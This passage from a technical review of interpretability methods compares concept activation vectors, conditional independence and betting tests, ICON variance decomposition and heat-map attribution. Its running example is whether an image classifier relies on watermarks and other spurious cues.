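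In most convolutional layers, a CAV also has separate weights for each position in the picture. A CAV trained on ImageNet's watermarked cartons may therefore stand for "Chinese text in the centre" and miss a response to text in a corner. A map of the CAV's length at each position reveals this:

$$N_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{ijc}^2}$$

Here *i* and *j* give the position and *c* runs over the channels. An even map suggests that position doesn't matter, unlike one with a bright centre. In the skin photos, the CAV for dark borders was strongest along the top edge. Flipping the example pictures at random made the classifier more accurate but hardly evened out the map.

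CAVs can also test whether an output depends on where a concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The CAV for stripes on the left had high scores, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random directions. The same method could show whether a carton output responds only to text in the centre.

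### Why more pictures steady the direction but not the score

The CAV depends on which random pictures the tester draws. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures. Experiments with 10 to 300 pictures confirmed this in networks for images, text and tables. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling, or hardly fell at all, as *N* grew.

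The reason is that the score turns each derivative into a yes or a no. Suppose the estimated derivative for one image varies around its true value μ with standard deviation σ/√*N*. The probability that it comes out positive is then

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Pictures *N* | Standard deviation of the derivative | P(positive) if μ = 0 | P(positive) if μ = 0.1σ |
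|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20σ | 50% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 50% | 84% |
| 400 | 0.05σ | 50% | 98% |

If the true derivative is zero, the estimate gets closer to zero but is still equally likely to be positive or negative. More images of the class don't necessarily help, because they all share one CAV and their signs can flip together. The last column shows that a small but real effect eventually gets a stable sign. Some of the plateaus in the experiments may therefore be slow declines that 300 pictures were too few to reveal.

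Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues object in *α-TCAV* (2026) that each run then has fewer pictures and a noisier CAV, which pulls the average towards 0.5. In the last column's example, one run with 400 pictures gives an expected score of 0.98 and a variance of 0.022. Four runs of 100 give 0.84 and 0.033, which are both worse. Sixteen runs of 25 lower the variance to 0.013, but they also lower the expected score to 0.69. Splitting helps most when the true effect is close to zero.

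### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

α-TCAV uses all the pictures for one CAV and replaces each yes or no with a number between 0 and 1. For each of the *m* images of the class, the tester divides the derivative *S*ᵢ by τᵢ, its standard deviation across possible draws of the pictures, and then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

A derivative far from zero still counts as almost 0 or 1, and one near zero counts as about a half. The constant κ sets how sharp the transition is, and a very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score. Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for κ. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the expected score matches the average of *s* separate runs, and the variance is no larger.

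For example, suppose a derivative is 0.02 and its standard deviation is 0.1. Ordinary TCAV counts it as 1. It counts as 0.58 with κ = 1 and as 0.54 with κ = 0.5, which matches five runs.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photos, using ten attributes, ten species and up to 400 pictures per CAV. When they used it to match five runs, the scores had nearly the same average as those from performing five runs, and less variance. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

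The score of a neutral concept still doesn't settle, however. If the true derivative is zero and all the class's images move together, the same normal model gives these standard deviations:

| Method | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| TCAV with one CAV | 0.50 |
| Average of five runs | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.29 |

Using more pictures doesn't reduce any of these, because τᵢ shrinks as fast as the derivative. With κ = 1, repeating the analysis is equally likely to give 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

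For the same reason, neither choice of κ measures the size of an effect. A derivative of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 counts as almost 1, so the first class in the earlier table would keep its perfect score. Using Φ(α*S*ᵢ) with a fixed α would solve both problems, since the score of a neutral concept would then approach 0.5 as the CAV improved. To choose α, the tester would have to decide how large a derivative matters.

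Smoothing can't correct a wrong direction either. Some attributes in the bird photos were more common in certain species, so a CAV for one of these attributes partly represented the species. Comparing birds only within each species gave noticeably different results, and Schnoor and colleagues note that their method doesn't remove this kind of error.

### One concept vector for all layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses the disagreement between layers. It compresses the CAVs from all layers to the same length, trains a small network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together, and merges them into one global vector. A decoder for each layer then turns this vector into a direction for that layer, and the tester computes TCAV scores as usual. The table gives the mean score across layers for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation in brackets.

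| Concept | GoogLeNet, before | GoogLeNet, after | MobileNetV2, before | MobileNetV2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.02) |

The layers agree much better after this training, but that is almost inevitable because the training penalises the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. A second penalty, with a third of the weight, keeps the new directions similar to the old ones. Directions that are wrong in the same way at every layer would satisfy the first penalty perfectly. In MobileNetV2, zigzags still score slightly higher than stripes for zebras, and the standard deviations are now smaller, which makes the result look more reliable.

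He and colleagues also altered the example pictures of dots to make dots seem important for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged version rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Merging therefore gives some protection against a fault in a single layer, but it can't show which layers were right. For a watermark, the tester can find out by pasting it onto the same photos and checking which layers' derivatives predict the change in the logit.

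## Separating a concept from others that occur with it

Pasting a watermark onto photos is informative because the tester decides which photos get one. Many other concepts can't be edited without changing something else. Making a round mole asymmetric, for example, also changes its area and the length of its border. For these concepts, the tester has to use photos in which the concept occurs naturally and control statistically for whatever usually occurs with it.

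### Random insertion and natural photos

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos, and watermarks are more common in the photos of cartons than in the others. Suppose also that a network's carton logit is 8 for every carton and 0 for everything else, with or without a watermark.

| Photos | Watermarked | Clean | Carton logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartons | 40 | 60 | 8 |
| Other objects | 10 | 890 | 0 |

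The mean carton logit is 6.4 for the watermarked photos and 0.5 for the clean ones, and the AUROC is 0.87. Yet the watermark does not change the logit in either row. The object is a confounder, meaning it affects the output and is also associated with the concept.

Now suppose the tester starts with clean versions of the same photos and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to add a watermark. About 50 cartons and 450 other objects get one, and the mean logit is about 0.8 in both the watermarked and clean groups. The coin toss is unrelated to the object, the background, the lighting and every unrecorded property. Chance can still put a few more cartons in one group than in the other, but comparing the clean and watermarked versions of every photo removes that imbalance.

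Labelling natural photos more carefully doesn't separate a concept from others that occur with it. The labels record which photos have watermarks, but the people who posted the photos chose which ones to watermark, and many of them were selling cartons, so watermarks and cartons still occur together.

Random insertion also allows a single test of all class outputs together. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026) builds on a method for randomised trials that tries to predict from the outcomes who received the treatment. If it can, the treatment had some effect. For watermarks, the tester would train a classifier to predict from the 1,000 logits whether a photo has a watermark, then check its predictions on new photos. With natural photos, this classifier would succeed just by recognising cartons, so the tester would have to check whether the logits improve the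 predictions of a classifier that is already given the true label.

### Holding the label fixed

That last comparison is a test of conditional independence. A class output is conditionally independent of watermarks, given the label, if knowing whether a photo has a watermark doesn't help to predict the output among photos with the same label. In symbols, with *f* for the output, *C* for the concept and *Y* for the label:

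$$f \perp C \mid Y$$

The network in the table meets this condition. To test for it, the tester can shuffle the watermark labels separately among the cartons and among the other photos, then check whether the real labels separate the outputs better than the shuffled ones. This is easy with two kinds of object but harder when the tester wants to hold many properties fixed, because few photos then match on all of them. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) notes that confounders with many dimensions are common in practice.

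*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) applies such tests to image classifiers. In its causal diagram, the true label influences which features an image has, and the network computes its prediction from some of those features. According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, two quantities can be statistically dependent only if one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction comes after the image, so it can't cause the feature, and the only common cause in the diagram is the label. If the feature and the prediction are still dependent among images with the same label, the feature must influence the prediction. The test requires the network's outputs but not its weights.

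One experiment tested this on 10,000 small synthetic images, each showing a box or a cross with random noise in every pixel. Seven patterns of six pixels appeared in every box and in no cross. The network had a single filter of the same size, so it could detect only one of them, and inspecting the filter showed which one. All seven patterns had squared correlations of at least 0.978 with the output. With the label held fixed, only the pattern the network used was still significantly related to the output (p < 0.001). The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98. The test works here because the noise makes each pattern slightly stronger in some boxes than in others, and the output varies with the strength of the pattern the network uses.

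Features in natural photos can be correlated. Suppose that watermarked photos of cartons usually have white backgrounds, other photos of cartons usually don't, and the network uses the background. Among cartons, the output will be higher for watermarked photos, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it depends on the watermark. The diagram leaves out this case because its other features are all independent of the tested one. The tester would also have to label the backgrounds and hold them fixed.

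### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Reimers and colleagues also tested whether the outputs of ML-GCN and SRN, two networks that list the objects in a photo, depended on an object's position. Of 80 classes of everyday objects, horizontal position mattered for 10 in ML-GCN and 16 in SRN, and vertical position mattered for 51 in ML-GCN and 54 in SRN. ML-GCN's training had included random left-right flips, which may explain why horizontal position mattered for fewer classes. The researchers concluded that ML-GCN was preferable because an object's position shouldn't affect its recognition. But the counts don't show how much position changed any output, so SRN could depend on position in more classes and still depend on it less overall.

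A test can miss a real dependence if there are too few images. The test detected a dependence on the object's area for 73 of ML-GCN's 80 classes, and the seven exceptions included "toaster" and "hairdryer". Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise these two objects by their surroundings. However, each appeared in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class, so the test may have missed a dependence on their area.

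Holding the label fixed can also remove the variation that matters. In another experiment, Reimers and colleagues tested a network that distinguishes white-throated sparrows from white-crowned sparrows. The white-throated species has a yellow patch near each eye and white markings on its throat. They found no significant dependence on the area or colour of either marking, and concluded that the network used neither. But the species largely determines whether a bird has the markings, so comparing birds of the same species mainly tests differences in size and shade. A network that recognised the species by the presence of a yellow patch would still appear not to use the patch. The test also used only 120 photos. With that many, a standard partial-correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.15 more than half the time.

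The method is most useful for concepts that are hard to edit, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion's shape. In a skin-lesion classifier, this symmetry was related to the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not detectably to the score for melanoma (p = 0.632).

Penzel and Denzler, one of whom helped develop this test, later criticised it for giving only binary results. They also cite a theorem that observations alone can't, in general, answer questions about interventions. The diagram of causes is what bridges this gap, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram. A tester willing to accept it can also estimate a size by averaging the differences within each label:

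$$\sum_y P(y)\,\big(E[f \mid C=1, Y=y] - E[f \mid C=0, Y=y]\big)$$

For the table at the start of this section, this average is 0, while the raw difference is 5.9. The average equals the causal concept effect if watermarked and clean photos with the same label differ in nothing else that affects the output. The formula also requires photos with and without the concept for every label. If every watermarked photo showed a carton, the tester could compare watermarked and clean photos only for cartons.

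### Testing by betting

Fixing the label controls for one confounder. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, instead hold a list of other concepts fixed, and use a test that also ranks the concepts. They measure how much of a concept an image contains by comparing the image's activations with a direction for that concept. In CLIP and similar networks, a user can get this direction by typing a word. The three kinds of importance they define are:

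- global importance, when the class output depends on the amount of the concept across many images;
- global conditional importance, when it still depends on that amount once the amounts of all the other listed concepts are known;
- local conditional importance, when, for a single image, adding the amount of the concept to what is known about some of the others changes the range of outputs to expect.

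For example, "stick" may be globally important for the class "dog" because dogs often carry sticks, but add no information about the classifier's output once the amounts of "tail" and "paws" are known.

To test global conditional importance, Teneggi and Sulam take one image at a time and draw a substitute for its amount of the concept, based on images whose other concepts are similar. If the concept adds nothing, the real amount and the substitute should fit the output equally well on average. A scoring function based on the earlier images measures the fit, and its results determine the payoff of a bet. The payoff κ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the real amount fits better. The tester starts with a wealth *K* of 1 and stakes a fraction *v* of it on each image:

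$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

The table follows an invented bet with a constant stake of one half.

| Image | Payoff | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.97 |

At the 5% level, the tester declares the concept important when wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If these four payoffs kept repeating, that would happen at image 19.

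If the concept adds nothing and the tester sets each stake before seeing its payoff, the payoffs average zero and the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would make the expected wealth greater than 1. The tester can therefore check the result after every image without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%, whereas checking ordinary p-values this way would raise it.

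Testing many concepts requires stricter thresholds. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. For *m* concepts and a rate of α, the *s*-th concept to be declared important needs a wealth of

$$\frac{m}{\alpha s}$$

With 20 concepts and a rate of 5%, the thresholds are 400 for the first finding, 200 for the second and 133 for the third. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which would require 400 for every finding.

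Concepts that reach their threshold sooner rank as more important. This ranking is more informative than a yes or no, but the number of images needed depends on how regular the relationship is and doesn't measure the effect's size in logits. A small, consistent effect can therefore reach the threshold before a large effect that occurs in few images. Teneggi and Sulam note that they don't yet have a mathematical guarantee for how quickly their tests finish.

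### What the betting tests found in images

Teneggi and Sulam first tested a network trained to count coloured digits in synthetic images. The number of red threes in an image depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, but not on the numbers of blue twos or purple sevens. The global test correctly treated blue twos and purple sevens as unimportant for the predicted number of red threes. The conditional test needed more data, and with only 100 images it ranked blue twos above green fives. It also needed a scoring function that could detect non-linear relationships, because a linear one almost never detected any dependence.

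In images that contained orange threes, the local test found green fives important for the predicted number of red threes. This probably reflects how the images were made, since those with more green fives tend to have a different number of red threes. The network probably doesn't look at green fives to count red threes. It counted digits with over 99% accuracy, and painting in another green five would presumably leave its count of red threes unchanged. Similarly, a watermark can be "important" for the carton output because it predicts that a carton is present. The list of concepts held fixed should therefore include the object itself.

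Teneggi and Sulam used the tests on photos of animals to rank 20 attributes for each of ten species, ten common in the species and ten absent from it, and checked how many of the top ten were common ones. The F1 score, which here equals the share of the top ten that were common, was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for an older method that replaces the classifier with a simpler one. Picking ten attributes at random would score 0.5 on average, so the conditional test did little better than chance. The F1 score isn't a clean measure of accuracy here, because a classifier can legitimately depend on an attribute the species lacks, for example by lowering the score for "lion" when a photo shows stripes.

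The local test did much better on bird photos, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.93. This task was easier because the tests used human labels for each concept instead of the network's estimates, and the attributes present in each photo were especially typical of the species.

The tests were also run on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. These photos have no concept labels, so the only possible check was whether eight networks ranked the concepts similarly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, the average agreement was 0.51 for the global test and 0.54 for the conditional one. A concept could also matter in one photo but not across the class. For example, "fishing" was important for a photo of an English springer (a dog breed) in water.

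The method has two main limitations for a tester interested in watermarks. The network may represent the typed word "watermark" poorly, in which case the measured amount mostly reflects something other than watermarks. The substitute amounts must also come from a good model of how concepts occur together, which gets harder to build as the list of concepts grows.

### Linear probes and partial R²

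Many audits use linear probes, which measure how well a concept can be decoded from a layer's activations. A probe's score also rises when the concept occurs with something else the layer represents, such as a carton.

Ordinary regression offers a simple correction. R² is the share of the variation in an output that a set of variables explains. In the table of 1,000 photos, the watermark label alone explains 29% of the variation in the carton logit. Once the regression also includes the object label, the watermark explains nothing more. The partial R² of a concept, as Rane and colleagues use the term, is this extra contribution:

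$$R^2(\text{all variables}) - R^2(\text{all variables except the concept})$$

Some statistics books divide this difference by the share of variation that the other variables leave unexplained, so a report should state which version it uses.

Partial R² fails when two variables are almost interchangeable. If watermarks and white backgrounds nearly always occur together, removing either one from the regression barely changes the fit, because the other provides nearly the same information. Both then have a partial R² close to zero, even if together they explain most of the variation in the output.

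### Splitting a layer's variance with ICON

Rane and colleagues developed ICON decomposition to handle many correlated concepts and layers with thousands of activations. It divides the variation in a layer among the supplied concepts, the true label (they call it the outcome) and an unexplained remainder.

1. Rescale every concept, the label and every activation to the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and label, and the weighted sum of activations, that vary together most strongly. This technique is called partial least squares.
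3. Remove what this pair accounts for, and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Within each pair, add the variables to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Credit each variable only with the variation that the earlier ones didn't explain.
5. Add up each variable's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

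The shares and the remainder always add up to 1, so they can be compared between layers. The order in step 4 determines which factor the shared variation is assigned to. Suppose the label alone explains 50% of the variation in an activation, the watermark alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 55%.

| Method | Label | Watermark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of each variable alone | 50% | 30% | 80% |
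| Partial R² | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| ICON's rule, label first | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| ICON's rule, watermark first | 30% | 25% | 55% |

Measuring each variable alone counts the shared 25% of the variation twice, and partial R² leaves it out. ICON assigns all of it to the variable with the larger weight. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and they acknowledge that the data can't determine how to divide shared variation.

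### The simulated benchmark

To compare methods against known answers, Rane and colleagues used a simulator to generate small images of coloured shapes and trained 90 networks on them. Of 100 possible concepts, 15 influenced the images, and many of the other 85 were correlated with those 15. The researchers calculated each concept's true importance by changing it in the simulator. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 images, and its error could range from 0 (exact agreement with the true shares of importance) to 1.

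| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (R² of each concept alone) |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| The logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Linear probes gave irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance when their correlation with relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6. With ICON, the increase was at most 1.2-fold. Rane and colleagues point out that the comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true answers are shares of variance, unlike probe scores.

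Partial R² was slightly better than ICON at the logit, and with about 5,000 images it also matched ICON's accuracy one layer earlier. In this benchmark, ordinary regression is therefore as good as ICON for testing a single class output, and it is easier to explain. ICON is better for internal layers when labelled images are scarce, because its error levelled off at about 250 images.

### The skin-image tests

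Rane and colleagues then trained ten skin-lesion classifiers, adding a microscope artefact to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma photos used for training. ICON's score for the artefact at the logits rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks. The artefact was present in the early layers of both a clean network and one trained with 40% of melanomas marked. It faded from the later layers of the clean network but remained up to the logits in the other.

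The clean network is the one from the false-alarm test in the first section, where the linear probe's score for the artefact reached 12% as the artefact became more correlated with melanoma in the test photos. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers throughout. Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training, adding it only to photos that already had the microscope artefact. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while TCAV scores based on a difference of means stayed at about 9% and those based on a trained classifier varied between 0.5% and 11%.

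These percentages are shares of the explained variation, so a score of 43% means 43% of what the supplied concepts and labels explained. The concepts and labels left about 80% or more of the variation unexplained in every hidden layer, and 42 to 55% at the logits of the two networks compared above. Rane and colleagues also assume that an artefact absent from training has no importance in the later layers. That is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar dark ring around a photo could still change the logits slightly.

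Researchers compared ICON with a conditional independence test on a network that predicted people's ages from brain scans. The linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept apart from age, but ICON gave it almost no importance. To test each concept for independence, the researchers used age and the other selected concepts to predict the network's output and, separately, the concept itself. They then checked whether the two sets of errors were correlated. The correlation was significant for three of the eight concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age, but not for employment status. ICON credited each of the three with only 0.1 to 0.4% of the variation in the output, so with 3,738 people, even tiny dependences were significant.

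### Missing concepts, linear methods and shared credit

ICON can assign credit only to the concepts on its list. A large remainder suggests that something is missing from the list but doesn't identify it. It can also come from concepts that the network represents non-linearly, which ICON's linear method can't fully capture. A small remainder doesn't prove that the list is complete. For example, if white backgrounds usually accompany watermarks but nobody labelled the backgrounds, the watermark will receive part of their credit.

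The rule for shared variation can also hide a real shortcut. If watermarks appear on nearly all cartons and nowhere else, the label and the watermark explain almost the same variation, and the rule assigns nearly all of it to whichever has the slightly larger weight. A network that relied entirely on watermarks could then appear to rely on the label. The skin-image tests don't show how often this happens, because Rane and colleagues measured the learned shortcut only in test photos where its correlation with melanoma was 0.30. They used higher correlations only for artefacts that the network had never seen in training. If the tester can insert the artefact into randomly chosen photos, this removes its correlation with the label and leaves almost no shared variation to assign.

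## Whether heat maps over a watermark show dependence

ICON decomposition and most of the other tests so far work only for concepts that the tester has already thought of. Heat maps, also called pixel attribution maps, do not require a list of concepts. A heat map scores every pixel of a photo for its contribution to a class output and displays the scores as colours. A 2026 experiment with cats and dogs casts serious doubt on the inference that a network relies on a watermark if the colours are strongest over it. The best-known example of this inference is a 2019 study of horse photographs.

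### How the pixels get their scores

For the horse photographs, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the class output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it:

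$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, typically the activation of *i* times the weight between them. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. The pixel scores add up, at least approximately, to the class output. The variant LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

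Integrated gradients, another common method, starts from a baseline image *b*, usually a black one, and gradually turns it into the photo *x*. Each pixel's score is its total change in brightness times its average gradient along the way:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

These scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), the difference between the class outputs for the photo and the baseline.

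### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small patches of the photo into a linear classifier. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions (a measure of how well a classifier ranks photos) of 81.6% and 80.5%.

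For one photo of a horse, the neural network's heat map was strongest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was strongest in the lower left corner, over a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and researchers had overlooked the tags for almost a decade.

When the team then removed the tag from the photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output and heat map hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits established that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, as the heat map had suggested.

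### The cat-and-dog experiment

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heat maps also highlight watermarks that are unrelated to the class. They took 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the unequal version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent logo with text near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the clean version none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the photos and five random initializations. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

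| Watermarks in training | Unequal test data | Balanced test data | Clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on unequal watermarks used them, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when watermarks no longer predicted the animal. The networks trained on balanced watermarks did equally well on all three test sets. If the watermark had made these networks more likely to predict "dog", they would have scored higher on the unequal test data.

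Clark and colleagues then made a watermarked copy of every clean test photo and computed heat maps for both versions. They used five methods: integrated gradients, the two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and deconvolution (an older method that runs the layers in reverse). For comparison, they applied an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and doesn't involve a network. They measured the watermark's relative importance as

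$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean absolute score of all pixels}}$$

The watermark's strokes cover 12% of the photo, so a value of 2 means they receive about a quarter of the total importance. The table gives the averages for watermarked photos.

| Method | Unequal watermarks in training | Balanced | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
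| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On clean photos, the same pixels had values between 1.0 and 1.2. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, and most strongly in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the photo had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in relative importance, while whether the training watermarks were unequal or balanced explained at most 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

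Clark and colleagues conclude that the heat maps mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the test photo rather than what the network learned. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark et al. (2024) had already found that popular attribution methods often did no better than edge filters at finding the pixels that mattered.

### How far the figures support the conclusion

The 3% understates how much the maps differ because it pools watermarked photos with clean ones, for which training made little difference to the scores. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photos alone, whether training was unequal or balanced explains roughly 10 to 20% of the variance. With LRP-αβ, if one watermarked photo were picked at random for the networks that used the shortcut and another for the balanced networks, the first would have the higher relative importance about three times out of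 four.

That is still little help to a tester with one network, because a value of 1.7 would seem about as alarming as 2.0. Each photo's score is also an average over five networks, so these figures don't show how much individual networks vary.

The 3% figure also excludes the networks trained on clean photos. With these included, training explained 8 to 31% of the variance. The maps for the clean-trained networks may not have been wrong. These networks couldn't have learned the watermark as a shortcut, but it evidently changed some of their outputs, because their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean photos to 0.87 on balanced ones. The balanced networks are therefore better evidence of false alarms.

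In the 2019 horse case, the classifier that used the tag was the Fisher vector one, and Lapuschkin and colleagues applied different LRP rules to it than to their neural network. Clark and colleagues used the neural network's settings, so their experiment differs from the horse case in this way too. That network ignored the tag, and its heat map didn't highlight it. The horse case therefore includes a heat map that correctly didn't highlight a tag, although one small tag is weak evidence against thousands of maps.

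The shortcut in the 2026 experiment was also fairly weak. A classifier using only the watermark would have had an AUROC of 0.80 on the unequal data, while one using only the animals could have reached about 0.90. A network with no other good cue might produce more distinctive maps. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how to build one by reassigning the labels so that the original content predicts them poorly, then adding a watermark that predicts them well.

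### Bright pixels and suppressor variables

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks were as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area in clean photos. Integrated gradients did the same in the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution still gave the watermarked area more importance, and LRP-αβ did so in most cases.

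The formula for integrated gradients explains much of this. With a baseline of zero, it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so a white watermark gets a large multiplier on the usual scale and a small one on the reversed scale. The reversal also changed the baseline from black to white, so the two maps arguably make different comparisons, but few people who look at a heat map are trying to compare the image with a black one.

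In another experiment, Clark and colleagues brightened or darkened whole photos of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter photos, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. Deconvolution did better, giving lightness extra importance in altered photos only when the network had learned lightness as a cue.

A heat map can also highlight a watermark because the network cancels it out. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a suppressor as a variable that is independent of the label but improves the prediction when combined with other variables. Suppose one pixel lies on the animal's face and another on the background, and a watermark adds 0.5 to both. The network computes its "dog" score as the face pixel minus the background pixel, which cancels the watermark.

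| Photo | Face pixel | Background pixel | Dog output | Scores from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.0 |
| Watermarked | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The background pixel now has a score of −0.5, although the watermark has no effect on the output. Subtracting that pixel keeps the output steady, so a repair that made the network ignore that pixel would make the output depend on the watermark.

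In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a similar two-variable case and found that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that such methods therefore can't answer questions about confounding. In the cat-and-dog experiment, however, suppression probably wasn't the main cause. Only the balanced networks had much reason to learn it, and they gave the watermark the least importance.

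### Signed maps for one class

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and didn't compute the maps for a particular class. Their maps therefore don't distinguish between evidence for "dog", evidence against it and two effects that cancel out. In the example above, the total of the absolute scores rises from 1 to 2, while the signed scores add up to 1 in both versions, which correctly shows no effect.

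Signed scores from integrated gradients add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), the classifier's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the difference between the totals for the watermarked and clean photos is therefore exactly the effect of inserting the watermark. The clean photo itself is a better baseline. Every pixel that the watermark left unchanged then has a score of zero, and the remaining scores add up to the effect.

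Signed maps for "dog" might therefore have separated the networks much better. The watermark's scores should add up to a positive number in the networks trained on unequal watermarks, even on photos of cats, and roughly cancel in the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues have published their code, so this would be easy to check. But as with TCAV, a tester who can paste the watermark can measure the total effect without a map, which would add only the effect's location, and the tester already knows that.

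Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recommend computing maps for the class associated with the suspected cue, but their results show that false alarms remain a problem. They inserted a tag into images and classed a network as relying on it if this changed more than 85% of other predictions to the tag's class, and as not relying on it if this changed less than 10%. They then scored how closely the heat maps matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 in those that didn't. For dog breeds, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77.

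They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps. Warning people about possible spurious cues didn't lower the median with heat maps further.

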